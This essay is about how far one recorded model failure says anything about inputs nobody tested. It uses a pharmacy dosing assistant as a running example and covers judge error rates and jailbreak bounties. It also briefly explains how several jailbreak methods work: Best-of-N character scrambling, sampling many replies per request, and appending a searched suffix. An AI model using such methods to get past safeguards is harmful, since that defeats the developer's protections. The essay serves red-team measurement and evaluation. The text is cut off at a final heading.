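# What a Model's Failure on Some Input Shows About Inputs Nobody Tested

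## What a claim of failure says: some inputs, all inputs, or a share of them

A language model is a program that takes text as input and produces text in reply. People mostly check whether a model is safe or reliable by sending it inputs, reading the outputs and counting the bad ones. Some testers work through a fixed list of questions. Others do red teaming, a term from war games and computer security for deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. Even a model that accepts only one page of text accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so every test report leaves some inputs untested. The people who read these reports usually care about how the model will handle future inputs that no tester has tried.

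"The model fails on dosage questions" may mean that it failed once, that it always fails, that it fails now and then, or that dosage is somehow a weak point. Each of these claims needs different evidence. People mix them up partly because English lets a speaker leave out how many inputs a claim covers.

### The parts of a claim

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website, a language model with standing instructions. It must never state a dose above the maximum in the chain's reference table. Before the launch, a tester writes 520 prompts and sends each one once. The assistant handles 519 correctly. The remaining prompt is a question about how much paracetamol a 44-pound child may take at one time. The maximum in the table is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is 300 milligrams for this child, who weighs about 20 kilograms. The assistant treats the 44 as kilograms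 and answers 660 milligrams.

What the tester found out depends on several things that test reports often leave vague, starting with what she tested. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper on how red teams compute and compare their success rates, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write a model's reply as L(P; φ), where P is the prompt and φ is the settings. The settings include the operator's standing instructions, the limit on reply length, and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. An assistant with a different φ may behave quite differently, so the 660-milligram answer is a result for one version of the assistant under one set of settings.

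The *input space*, X, is the set of all inputs a claim is about. For the pharmacy, let X be every text prompt of up to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write). The chain could also choose a much narrower X, such as every English question about a medicine it sells. The claim "the assistant never overstates a dose" is much stronger over the wide X than over the narrow one. The *test set*, T, is the finite set of inputs that somebody tried, here the 520 prompts.

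The *failure criterion* is the rule that fixes which outputs count as failures for a given input. The pharmacy's rule leaves some cases unclear. The assistant might state the right dose per kilogram and leave a parent to multiply it by 44, or it might mention 660 milligrams as an example of an overdose. Such gaps are common. After a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed what it means to "break" a model, and what counts as a failure at all, among the field's unsettled questions. A precise criterion can also have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a red team could define bad behaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus".

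The *judge* is the person or program that reads the outputs and applies the criterion, and it can err. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge, J, from the true criterion, s, because a test yields J's verdicts, but people draw conclusions about s. If the judge errs, a recorded failure may not be a failure at all, but we will assume for now that the pharmacy's judge is always right.

The last part is the *threat model*, a statement of who supplies the inputs, with what access, effort and aims. A tired parent at two in the morning is one threat model. A prankster who spends a weekend trying to get a screenshot of a lethal recommendation is another. (Chouldechova and colleagues use the term more broadly, for a bundle of the success criterion, a probability distribution over the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack. It is easier to see which part of a claim is doing the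 work if these stay separate.)

### Five things that "the assistant fails" can mean

Assume for now that the settings remove all chance, so that each prompt has exactly one reply and either passes or fails for good. The tester, her manager and a journalist might then make any of these claims:

- Some x in T fails. This is the tester's record.
- Some x in X fails. This is an *existential claim*: at least one input in a stated set makes the model fail.
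- No x in X fails. This is a *universal claim*, and it is what the chain would like to promise its customers.
- The failure rate under D is p. This is a *rate claim*. D is a probability distribution over X, that is, a rule that gives every prompt its chance of turning up, and p is the total chance that D gives to the failing prompts.
- "The assistant fails at unit conversion." This is a *generic claim*, which leaves open how many inputs it covers.

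The prompt about the 44-pound child, together with the version and settings that produced the bad answer, is a *witness*, a specific case that shows an existential claim is true. The table shows which claims follow from which. "Open" means that the claim on the left does not settle the matter.

| If this holds | Some x in X fails | No x in X fails | Some x outside T fails | Failure rate under D |
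|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some x in T fails | true | false | open | open |
| No x in T fails, and T is smaller than X | open | open | open | open |
| Some x in X fails | true | false | open | open |
| No x in X fails | false | true | false | zero |
| The rate under D is p, above zero | true | false | true if p exceeds the share D gives to T, otherwise open | p |
| The rate under D is zero | open | open | open | zero |
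| The generic claim | true on most readings | false on most readings | open | open |

The top row describes the pharmacy's situation. T is part of X, so one failure in T is enough to disprove the promise that no prompt in X fails. The entry in the third column is still "open" because the failing prompt is in T, and the record is consistent with its being the only prompt in X that fails. This is easy to miss because nearly all of X is untested, so "There are prompts in X that make the assistant overstate a dose" sounds like a claim about untested prompts.

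Hardly anyone would believe that the assistant misreads 44 pounds but handles 43 and 45 correctly. Their doubt is reasonable, but it rests on experience of how such systems fail and on a guess about what caused this error, and either could be wrong. The claim that the assistant also fails on nearby inputs therefore needs separate evidence.

The record fixes no rate either. One failure in 520 is 0.19 percent, and that figure is a fact about the 520 prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it with a clinical trial. If 65 percent of the patients on a new drug survive three years and 40 percent of those on the old one do, the two numbers describe the people in the trial. Anyone who concludes that the new drug works better for patients in general makes a further, inferential claim, which depends on how the people in the trial relate to those outside it. The tester may have written her 520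 prompts to be as nasty as possible, or she may have copied them from a leaflet. Parents in a country that weighs its children in kilograms might never mention pounds. All that strictly follows from the witness is that p is at least as large as the chance D gives to that one prompt, which may be minute or zero. (If she had drawn the prompts at random from D, statistics would let her say more, with a margin of error.)

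A known failure rate can sometimes show that untested inputs fail, even where a single failure cannot. Suppose the 520 test prompts in T together make up a millionth of what customers will ask, and the assistant is known to fail on a thousandth of what customers ask. Even if it failed on every prompt in T, most of its failures would still lie outside T. This inference requires knowing the rate. A rate of zero doesn't imply "no x in X fails", because D may give no weight to some inputs in X, such as questions in Hungarian.

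A *clean result*, a test or search that recorded no failure, has the fewest entries in the table. If all 520 prompts had passed, the status of every claim about the rest of X would be unchanged. The exception is when T includes every input in X. The chain could make this possible by replacing free text with a form that offers 40 medicines and 12 weight bands. That would allow only 480 inputs, so 480 tests would settle the universal claim for the version and settings tested. The software writer Hillel Wayne makes this point in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. He adds that even where the possible inputs are endless, tests do show the absence of errors on the inputs tested, which is true, but customers rarely send those exact inputs.

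The generic claim is the vaguest of the five. People accept that ducks lay eggs although male ducks lay none, and the form of the sentence doesn't show what share of ducks must lay eggs for it to be true. "The assistant fails at unit conversion" may mean that it fails on at least one conversion, on most of them, or more often on conversions than on other questions. "Language models fail at negation" also leaves open which models. If a critic produces thirty correct conversions, the speaker can answer that he never said "always", though a reader who saw only the headline may well have understood it that way. A generic claim is still useful as a hunch about where to test next. To use it as a finding, someone has to restate it as a claim that the model fails on some, all, or a given share of a stated set of prompts.

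### A patch for one prompt

Suppose the chain's developer reads the report and adds a filter that recognises the exact wording of the failing prompt and sends a fixed correct answer. When the tester reruns her 520 prompts, all of them pass, so the claim "some x in T fails" is no longer true. But the parent of a 45-pound child still gets the same answer as before the filter was added.

Developers of real products do something close to this. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, answered the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" with numbers that took no account of a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Google removed the summary for that question and for a similar one about liver function tests. The removal covered only specific flagged phrases, according to Android Authority's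 *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). People who typed "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range" still got a summary, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’*. Those summaries were also removed some hours later, according to iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information*. In the same article, a director of the British Liver Trust complained that Google can shut off the summary for a single search result without tackling the larger problem of AI Overviews for health.

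The reworded searches show that the first block did not cover the whole topic. They do not by themselves show that the summaries they returned were wrong, and Google disputed even the original cases. Its clinicians found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". So the two sides disagreed about what counted as a failure as well as how many inputs failed. Passing a re-test on the reported prompts is weak evidence of a repair, because the system would also pass if the developer had only blocked those prompts.

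### Popper's ravens and Dijkstra's multiplier

Philosophers of science worked out the asymmetry between finding a failure and finding none long before language models existed. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, was writing about laws of nature. He noted that "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "there is no raven that is not black", so the denial of a universal statement is always an existential one, and vice versa. A single white raven, once everyone accepts the sighting, verifies the statement that there are white ravens and refutes the statement that all ravens are black. No single sighting can refute the first statement or verify the second. Popper called both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable" because evidence can settle each in only one direction. He added that the logical relations are symmetrical, and that the asymmetry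 arises because we observe single cases, which can verify only existential statements and refute only universal ones.

A critic who says only that "some prompt makes the pharmacy assistant overstate a dose" makes a claim that no number of clean tests can contradict. Popper described the same problem in chemistry. The bare claim that an element with atomic number 72 exists gave chemists nothing to check, and their searches failed until Bohr deduced several of the element's properties from his theory. They then found the element, now called hafnium. The critic can similarly make his claim testable by predicting that a tester will find a failing prompt within 200 tries among questions with weights in pounds, so that 200 clean tests on such questions would count against him.

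Popper also drew a distinction that matters for software, between numerical and strict universality. "No human being now living is taller than eight feet" is numerically universal because it covers a finite class of people. Given enough time, somebody could measure them all. A law about all oscillators at every place and time is strictly universal, and nobody can check all its cases. The pharmacy's promise is numerically universal because there are only finitely many prompts of up to 1,000 tokens. Testing could therefore verify it in principle, and one might hope that with enough computers it could do so in practice.

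Dijkstra (1969), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, used a much smaller example to show that testing every input is impractical. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. The circuit accepts 2^54 different pairs, about 18 million billion. One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, and at 20 microseconds each, testing every pair would take more than 11,000 years. (He wrote "more than 10 000 years".) A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens accepts 10^50 different prompts of exactly ten tokens, the length of a short question.

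Dijkstra drew two conclusions from the multiplier, and the less famous one explains why anybody wants a universal claim. The circuit will carry out almost none of its possible multiplications in its working life, so it would be enough to get those few right. But nobody knows in advance which few they will be, so users have to demand that every possible multiplication is correct. The pharmacy is in the same position with its customers. His other conclusion was about evidence. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only sample, and "whole classes of in some sense critical multiplications may remain untested". He concluded that program testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". *Structured programming*, his working paper of the same month, repeated the line and argued that a proof of correctness should therefore depend only on the text of the program,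 an idea from which much of formal verification starts.

The line about bugs is too strong as an absolute statement, as the form with 480 inputs shows, but it holds for anything that accepts free text. CSET restated it for red teaming in 2025, saying that a red team can prove that a vulnerability exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and that its results are a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions. Readers still often take "we red-teamed this model" to mean that the model is safe.

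### One attack for every question, or an attack for each question

So far each claim has had one "some" or one "all" in it. Claims about attacks on a model often have both, and then the order matters. A jailbreak is a piece of text that gets a model to answer a question its developer wants it to refuse. Take a list of forbidden questions and compare two claims:

- There is an attack a such that, for every question q, a gets the model to answer q.
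- For every question q, there is an attack a that gets the model to answer q.

If one attack works on every question, then every question has an attack that works on it. The reverse does not follow, because different questions may need different attacks.

OpenAI has offered more money for one prompt that works on every question than for several prompts that together cover them all. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted researchers to get the model past ten questions on biological and chemical safety. It offered $25,000 to the first person to clear all ten with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to clear all ten with several different prompts. The later *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* again offered $25,000 for a single prompt, this time over five questions, but listed no fixed sum for clearing them with several.

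It makes sense to pay more for a universal jailbreak than for a set of separate prompts. Anyone can paste a single template in front of a new question, including people who could never have found it, whereas an attacker with ten separate prompts may have to start again at question eleven. But "universal" in these contests means only that the prompt worked on all ten questions, or all five, which strictly shows nothing about the next one. Readers who see "universal jailbreak" in a news story therefore need to know which questions it was tested on.

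The same ambiguity can occur in the pharmacy's report. "You can get the assistant to overstate the dose of any drug" might mean that one opening sentence works for every drug in the catalogue. It might also mean that a tester who spends an afternoon on a given drug has always found some wording that works for it. The difference matters to a developer, who can look for a single opening sentence and train the assistant against it, whereas needing a separate wording for each drug suggests that the assistant has not reliably learned the maximum doses.

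### When "some input fails" is true of every model

Existential claims are easy to prove, and some are uninformative because they are true of every model. One example is the claim that a model can give a particular reply to some prompt. A language model usually writes by sampling, so the same prompt can get different replies. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The usual formula divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some chance at every step, and every finite string of tokens has some chance of being the reply to any prompt.

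The string "this child may take 660 milligrams" is one of those. If the model gives each token in a 20-token version of that sentence a chance of just one in a million, the whole sentence has a chance of 10^-120. That is above zero. So "there is a prompt to which the assistant could reply with an overdose" is true of this assistant, of every rival product and of any repaired version, as long as they sample from the full distribution. (Many operators cut off the least likely tokens before the draw, and a computer may round a tiny probability to zero. A claim whose truth depends on such details is not much of a safety finding.)

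The obvious fix is to set a threshold on the *elicitation probability*, the probability that one sampled output for a fixed input shows the behaviour in question. The claim "some prompt in X has an elicitation probability of at least one in a thousand" can be false. The choice of threshold should depend on how often people will try. If the elicitation probability is q, the chance of at least one bad reply in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − q)^K. When q is one in a thousand, that chance is about 1 percent in ten tries and 63 percent in a thousand. When q is 10^-120, it is practically zero for any feasible K.

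An *attack success rate* is the fraction of attempted attacks that the judge counted as successful, but Chouldechova and colleagues observe that researchers generally report the fraction of forbidden requests that the attacker got the model to answer, and that they allow different numbers of tries per request. In one comparison on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, a method called Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, scored 0.31. For each request, Generation Exploitation produced 392 replies, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. Greedy Coordinate Gradient ran a 500-step search for a string of characters to append to the request, then got one reply. A request that succeeds one time in a hundred will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98. The 0.89 is roughly the share of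 requests for which an existential claim is true, namely that at least one of the 392 replies was bad.

To find out how much the repetition contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 forbidden requests from another study and sent them to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack. They drew 50 replies per request at a high temperature, and for 83 percent of the requests at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the other study had scored 0.88 on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but it is fair to doubt how much some of the cleverer methods add. In another experiment, with 100 requests, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 under most settings, while the rate for "at least one of 49" rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had gone from practically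 no chance of success to a small one, and 49 draws are enough for many such requests to succeed at least once.

A threshold does not rule out every trivial claim, because some prompts produce the bad output with near certainty and still prove little. If a tester asks an assistant to repeat the sentence "a child of 44 pounds may take 660 milligrams", an assistant that follows instructions will probably repeat it. So if X includes every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens, and any overdose in the output counts as a failure, the existential claim is true of practically every competent model. In general, a larger X makes an existential claim easier to satisfy and a universal claim harder, so a tester who wants an existential claim to be informative has to keep X small. She could restrict it to prompts that ask for a dose and do not already contain the answer.

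The threat model determines which prompts to leave out of X. If the chain is worried about parents who want to know a dose, it can leave out prompts that dictate an overdose for the model to repeat. Parents asking for a dose don't dictate it first, and someone who typed the overdose learns nothing from reading it back. If the chain is worried about a prankster who only needs a picture of the company's logo above a dangerous number, a prompt that dictates the number is a valid witness.

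## When one recorded failure proves that a failure exists

The prompt about the 44-pound child proves that a failure exists only if the tester's judge is always right and each prompt has exactly one reply. Real tests seldom meet either condition. Judges make mistakes, sometimes thousands in one test, and the same prompt can get a correct dose one day and an overdose the next. A recorded failure may therefore show very little.

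### What has to be true of the record

A recorded output proves that a failure exists only if it meets the claim's definition of failure. Testers sometimes get this wrong. In a critique of red-team comparisons, Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from another team's study. Complying with any of them was supposed to violate large providers' usage policies. But one prompt asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how adult websites charge their subscribers. Answering these breaks no policy on any reasonable reading, so even an accurate record of a model answering them doesn't show a policy violation. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one where a compliant answer clearly violates OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that are plainly fine.

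A test's criterion for failure can also support a narrower claim than the headline. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research group FAR.AI, counted a reply about weapons or cyberattacks as a failure if it was specific, actionable and relevant to the request, without checking whether the instructions would work. Its records can show that a model complied with such a request, but someone who knows the subject would have to check the instructions to establish that they work.

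The input has to be one that the people in the threat model could send. A tester with a developer's account can delete the pharmacy assistant's standing instructions or turn the temperature up to 2, but a customer on the website can't do either. If the assistant recommends an overdose only after those changes, that proves someone with developer access could get the recommendation, but not that a customer could.

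The record also has to identify the model version and its settings, so that readers know which assistant failed. Somebody should also be able to reproduce the failure. A failure that never recurs still happened, but a reader who has only the log can't tell a real failure from a reply that the logging software cut off, or from a prompt that the tester edited before pasting it into the report.

### How many flags are real

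A *flag* is a judge's verdict that an output failed. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags.

Suppose the pharmacy chain automates its testing. A program sends 10,000 prompts, and the assistant overstates the dose in 50 of its replies, or 0.5 percent. A script judges the replies, flagging any that mention a number of milligrams above the maximum in the table. Its sensitivity is 0.9, so it flags 45 of the 50 replies that overstate the dose. Its false-positive rate is 0.3, because many correct replies mention a high number to warn against it, so it also flags 2,985 of the 9,950 acceptable replies. Of the 3,030 flagged replies, 45 overstate the dose, or 1.5 percent.

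The general formula is Bayes' rule. Let r be the share of attempts that really failed, t the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Real failures that the judge flags make up r·t of all attempts, and false flags make up (1 − r)·f, so the share of flags that are real is

r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f).

The share of flags that are real depends heavily on r. If half of all attempts failed, 75 percent of this judge's flags would be real. At 5 percent the share drops to 14 percent, and at 0.5 percent it is the 1.5 percent above. Someone who checks the judge on equal numbers of good and bad replies will think it decent, and will then greatly overestimate how many of its flags are real when failures are rare.

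*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on automated security testing, gives the figures 0.9 and 0.3 as rough estimates for scorers that match word patterns, but cites no measurement for them. The team did encounter the problem in its own work, where its software reported many successful jailbreaks. When the team read the outputs, most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase back.

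Judges built from language models do better. Timm and colleagues used three scoring programs based on GPT-5.4-mini and recorded a failure only if all three agreed. They compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 outputs and found a false-positive rate of 2.3 percent and a sensitivity of 76.4 percent. But at those rates, the pharmacy's 10,000 attempts would still produce about 38 real flags and 229 false ones, so about six out of seven flags would be false.

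That calculation is only a rough guide, because error rates don't transfer well from one set of outputs to another. Timm and colleagues chose 400 of their 600 outputs so that half of them had been flagged and half had not. If flags are rarer than that in practice, this sample overstates both the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate also varied by subject. It was 7.6 percent for chemical threats and under 3 percent for every other subject. The HarmBench classifier, an older and widely used judge, had a false-positive rate of 26.8 percent in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), on a set that included 100 harmless exchanges chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

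Small samples add to the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 for a different task, deciding whether two points from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The judge was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors in 94 is an error rate of 3.2 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from under 1 percent to about 9 percent. A team would have to label thousands of acceptable outputs to show that a judge's false-positive rate is as low as 0.1 percent, and few do.

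A judge's low sensitivity matters less when the goal is to prove that a failure exists. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested three general-purpose models as judges on 596 human-labeled outputs and found sensitivities from 0.06 to 0.65. Low sensitivity makes a judge miss real failures, which matters a great deal when a test finds none, but it doesn't make the judge report false ones.

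### Why a long search needs a better judge

Now suppose the assistant never overstates a dose, and the judge has a false-positive rate of only 0.1 percent. In 10,000 trials the judge still produces about ten flags, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. The tester needs only one failure to report that a failure exists, but all of her roughly ten candidates are false positives.

The same judge would be accurate enough for estimating a failure rate, since its mistakes would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the estimate. A claim that a failure exists is much more vulnerable to those mistakes because it can rest on a single output, and a longer search gives the judge more chances to misjudge one.

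Some attack methods make a judge's errors more likely to be recorded as failures. Best-of-N slightly scrambles the characters of a request, sends up to 10,000 variants, and keeps the reply that a judge considers most harmful. It will find real failures if there are any, but it will also find harmless replies that the judge misreads. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful during five kinds of attack on four openly available models. They found that only 1,437 (about 22 percent) were harmful and the other 5,205 were harmless. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N looked like the most successful attack, but it came last once false flags were corrected for.

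*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each forbidden request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply has a 22 percent chance of being a real failure, and the judge's errors are independent, ten flagged replies have a little over a 90 percent chance of including at least one real failure. But the errors are probably not independent, because ten scrambled versions of one request tend to get similar replies, and a judge that misclassifies one may misclassify them all.

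An easier way to settle whether a failure exists is to read the flagged outputs. The pharmacy's script produced 3,030 flags, of which 45 were real overdoses. Someone reading them in random order will reach the first real overdose after about 66 replies on average and can stop there. Estimating a rate would take far more labelling. It is odd that reports of new attacks so often rely on the judge's final decision when checking it takes so little reading.

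### A second judge

If nobody has time to read the flagged replies, a second judge can check them. Before any verdict, the odds that a reply contains an overdose are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. A flag multiplies those odds by the judge's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate, which for the script is 0.9/0.3 = 3. Noumi and colleagues give an example of a second judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, whose flag multiplies the odds by another 8.5. The odds are then 25.5 to 199, so about 11 percent of the replies that both judges flag contain an overdose. In their example, where 5 percent of attempts are real failures, the second judge raises the share of flagged attempts that are real failures from 14 to 57 percent.

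So a second judge helps a lot, but it isn't enough when failures are rare. To be 95 percent sure that a flag in the pharmacy's test marks a real failure, the chain would need judges that together multiply the odds of a real failure by nearly 3,800.

Multiplying also requires that the two judges err independently, and model judges mostly don't. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a ten-judge panel was worth 3.5 independent judges, and that adding a judge that differed from an existing one only in its random training seed raised the figure by just 0.11. Neither panel was judging jailbreaks, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found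 the same pattern among jailbreak judges, which agreed almost unanimously on several kinds of harmful request where people disagreed with them.

The second judge should therefore work differently from the first. Noumi and colleagues suggest a model from another provider, another kind of evidence, or a rule that checks something the first judge cannot be fooled about. The pharmacy's case is easy because a person can read the child's weight, multiply it by 15 milligrams and compare the answer with the reply. When the criterion takes judgement, people disagree too. Two of Timm and colleagues' annotators labelled the same outputs, and their agreement reached 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team later did a blind relabelling of every case where the judge and the human label disagreed.

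Sending the same prompt again can expose a logging error or a one-off fault in the service, but it does little to catch a grading script that misclassifies a certain kind of reply. If the script wrongly flags 30 percent of acceptable replies, it will flag about 30 of 100 new replies from an assistant that never overstates a dose, and the failure will look reproducible. So someone has to check the new replies as carefully as the original one.

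### One failure in a hundred samples

Suppose a pharmacist has checked every reply, so the judge's accuracy is no longer in doubt, and the assistant chooses its words partly at random. She sends the prompt about the 44-pound child 100 times and gets one reply with an overdose. The best estimate of the elicitation probability q is 1 percent, but the 95 percent interval is about 0.03 to 5.4 percent.

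The two ends are the values of q beyond which the result would be surprising. If q were below 0.03 percent, the chance of seeing any overdose in 100 samples would be under 2.5 percent. If q were above 5.4 percent, the chance of seeing at most one would be under 2.5 percent. Her result is compatible with every value in between, and the largest of these is about 200 times the smallest.

The lower end is still useful. A probability of 0.03 percent is about 1 in 4,000, far above the tiny chance that any given string has of being the reply. If 4,000 parents ask this question in a year, more likely than not at least one will get the wrong answer.

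This interval is only valid if the 100 samples are fresh. The tester originally noticed this prompt because it was the one out of 520 that failed. If every one of her prompts had an elicitation probability of 1 in 500, she would expect about one failure somewhere in the list, and whichever prompt it landed on would look special. She should therefore leave the failure that drew her attention out of the count and estimate q from new samples only. (How elicitation probabilities vary from one prompt to the next is important for forecasting rare failures.)

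If the new samples all pass, they don't refute the original record, because a prompt with a q of 1 in 1,000 produces no failures in 100 samples 90 percent of the time. They are evidence against the stronger claim, which people often read into a screenshot, that the assistant *usually* fails on this input, meaning that q is above one half. One real failure is enough to show that the assistant *can* fail on the input, but it is very weak evidence for the stronger claim. Five fresh samples that all fail are much better evidence, since a prompt with a q of one half or less would produce such a run at most about 3 percent of the time.

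Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model sorted the replies into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of prompts got more than one label. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so a tester who sent it only once could have reported any of the three.

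Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token, reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Across five runs, 5 to 12 percent of prompts still got different labels. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips that run the model, which can change which token is picked when two have nearly equal scores. For one model, noise in the judge's labels also caused at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature zero. Larger commercial models may well vary less, but these figures don't show by how much.

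### What remains after an update

A recorded failure shows that one version of a model failed under one set of settings, and no later update changes that. If the pharmacy chain's assistant overstated a dose on 3 March, that remains true after the chain replaces the assistant in April. Someone has to test the new assistant on the same prompt to find out whether it fails too.

The FAR.AI tests gave mixed results on whether a model's recorded failures carry over to its successor. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and its successor, Grok 4.5, in the week of 13 July. Of an expert's 500 attacks, ten got Grok 4.3 to comply with at least three quarters of the questions on biological weapons, and none did so with Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the number of such attacks stayed about the same or rose. It would therefore have been wrong to assume either that the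 old failures carried over in every subject or that the update had fixed them all. The zero for biology also doesn't show that all ten attacks stopped working, because an attack that still succeeded on half of the questions would not have been counted.

Chance affects re-testing an old witness just as it affected finding it. Suppose a prompt failed 30 times in 100 before an update and passes 100 times in a row afterwards. If the failure rate were still 30 percent, such a run would practically never happen, so something has changed. But a prompt with a failure rate of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 times in a row with no change. A developer who reruns a rare failure a few times and sees it pass therefore has little evidence that it is fixed.

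Sometimes nobody can rerun a failed test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because their providers often change or withdraw them without notice. Once a model has been changed or withdrawn, the saved record is the only evidence of the failure, and its value depends on what the tester wrote down.

### What others need in order to check

Forms for reporting failures often collect too little information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the person used it, and the person's location, which matters for local law. Most of the forms collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to an open text box. The name "Claude", for instance, covers several model families and versions, with and without extended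 reasoning, used on a website, through an API or inside other companies' products. But long forms put people off. The forms in the survey had between 7 and 53 fields.

For the pharmacy, a report that others can check would contain the whole conversation up to the failure, the complete reply, the date, the version, the standing instructions and the temperature. It would also include the maximum dose, how the judge applied it, and whether a person had read the reply. Noumi and colleagues' procedure saves the prompt, the reply, and the model's identifiers and parameters before any judge sees them. It saves a hash with them, which is a short code computed from the content so that later changes can be detected.

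The report should also state how many new responses the tester sampled from the failing prompt, how many of those failed, and how many prompts she tried before finding this one. Testers tend to leave these numbers out. Without the number of prompts tried, a reader can't judge how many false flags to expect, or tell a search of 10,000 prompts from a failure found on the first try.

Researchers may withhold a recorded failure for safety reasons. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their published report and gave the full version to the affected companies. Governments, safety institutes and established researchers can request the full version. Withholding details does not make the claim that a failure exists less true, but most readers cannot check it and have to rely on the people who have seen the outputs.

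## From one failing input to a kind of input

Suppose a pharmacist has confirmed that the chain's assistant nearly always recommends 660 milligrams of paracetamol for a 44-pound child. The chain will want to know whether the assistant also gets the dose wrong for a 45-pound child, for ibuprofen, or when the same question is worded differently. The one failing input doesn't settle any of this. In a few settings, people can prove mathematically that a failure extends to inputs nobody tried, but for a chatbot, someone has to run an experiment.

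### When nearby inputs must fail too

Suppose the chain also has a small program that reads a child's weight from a scale and returns a dose of syrup in millilitres. Let the score s(w) be the dose it returns for a weight of w kilograms, minus the maximum dose for that weight. The program fails whenever s(w) is above zero. At 20 kilograms, it exceeds the maximum dose by a margin m of 0.6 millilitres. Suppose someone has also proved that the score never changes by more than 3 millilitres per kilogram. Mathematicians call such a bound a Lipschitz constant, L.

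Going from 20 kilograms to another weight w can lower the score by at most L times the distance between them, so

s(w) ≥ m − L·|w − 20|.

The right-hand side stays above zero as long as the distance is less than m/L, which is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The program therefore overdoses every child who weighs between 19.8 and 20.2 kilograms, although nobody has tested any weight except 20. We can't tell from this argument whether the program is right or wrong at 20.3 kilograms.

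The argument works just as well for an input made of thousands of numbers, such as a photograph, once someone has defined a distance between two inputs. (Formal verifiers use the same reasoning to prove that a correct answer stays correct around an input.)

L has to be a proven bound. Testing 50 weights and finding that the score never changed faster than 3 millilitres per kilogram from one to the next isn't enough, because the program might behave differently between two of them. If the program switches to another dosing table at 20.1 kilograms, the score can jump there, and then no L exists for that stretch. A very cautious bound is valid but less useful, since L = 300 shrinks the guaranteed radius to two grams.

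### Why a prompt has no such neighbourhood

To use this argument on text, we need a distance between prompts. One option is to count the words that differ, which puts both "45 pounds" and "44 kilograms" one word away from "44 pounds". But 660 milligrams is the correct maximum for a child of 44 kilograms, so the same reply to that prompt would pass.

This one neighbour makes the guarantee useless. The excess dose is 360 milligrams at the failing prompt and zero one word away, so L is at least 360 milligrams per word. The margin is also 360 milligrams, so the guarantee covers only prompts less than one word away, and the only such prompt is the one the tester already tried. The same thing happens whenever changing a single word can turn a failure into a pass, which is nearly always possible in ordinary language.

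A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and most of its calculations on those numbers are continuous. There may well be a small region around the failing prompt's vectors in which the model keeps making the same mistake. But customers send tokens, and there are gaps between different tokens' vectors, so the region contains no other prompt that anyone could type unless it reaches another token's vector. The region may be that large, but the margin argument can usually guarantee only a tiny part of it. This is because the simplest way to bound L for a network with many layers is to multiply the bounds for each layer, and the product gets very large.

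### Testing a suspected cause

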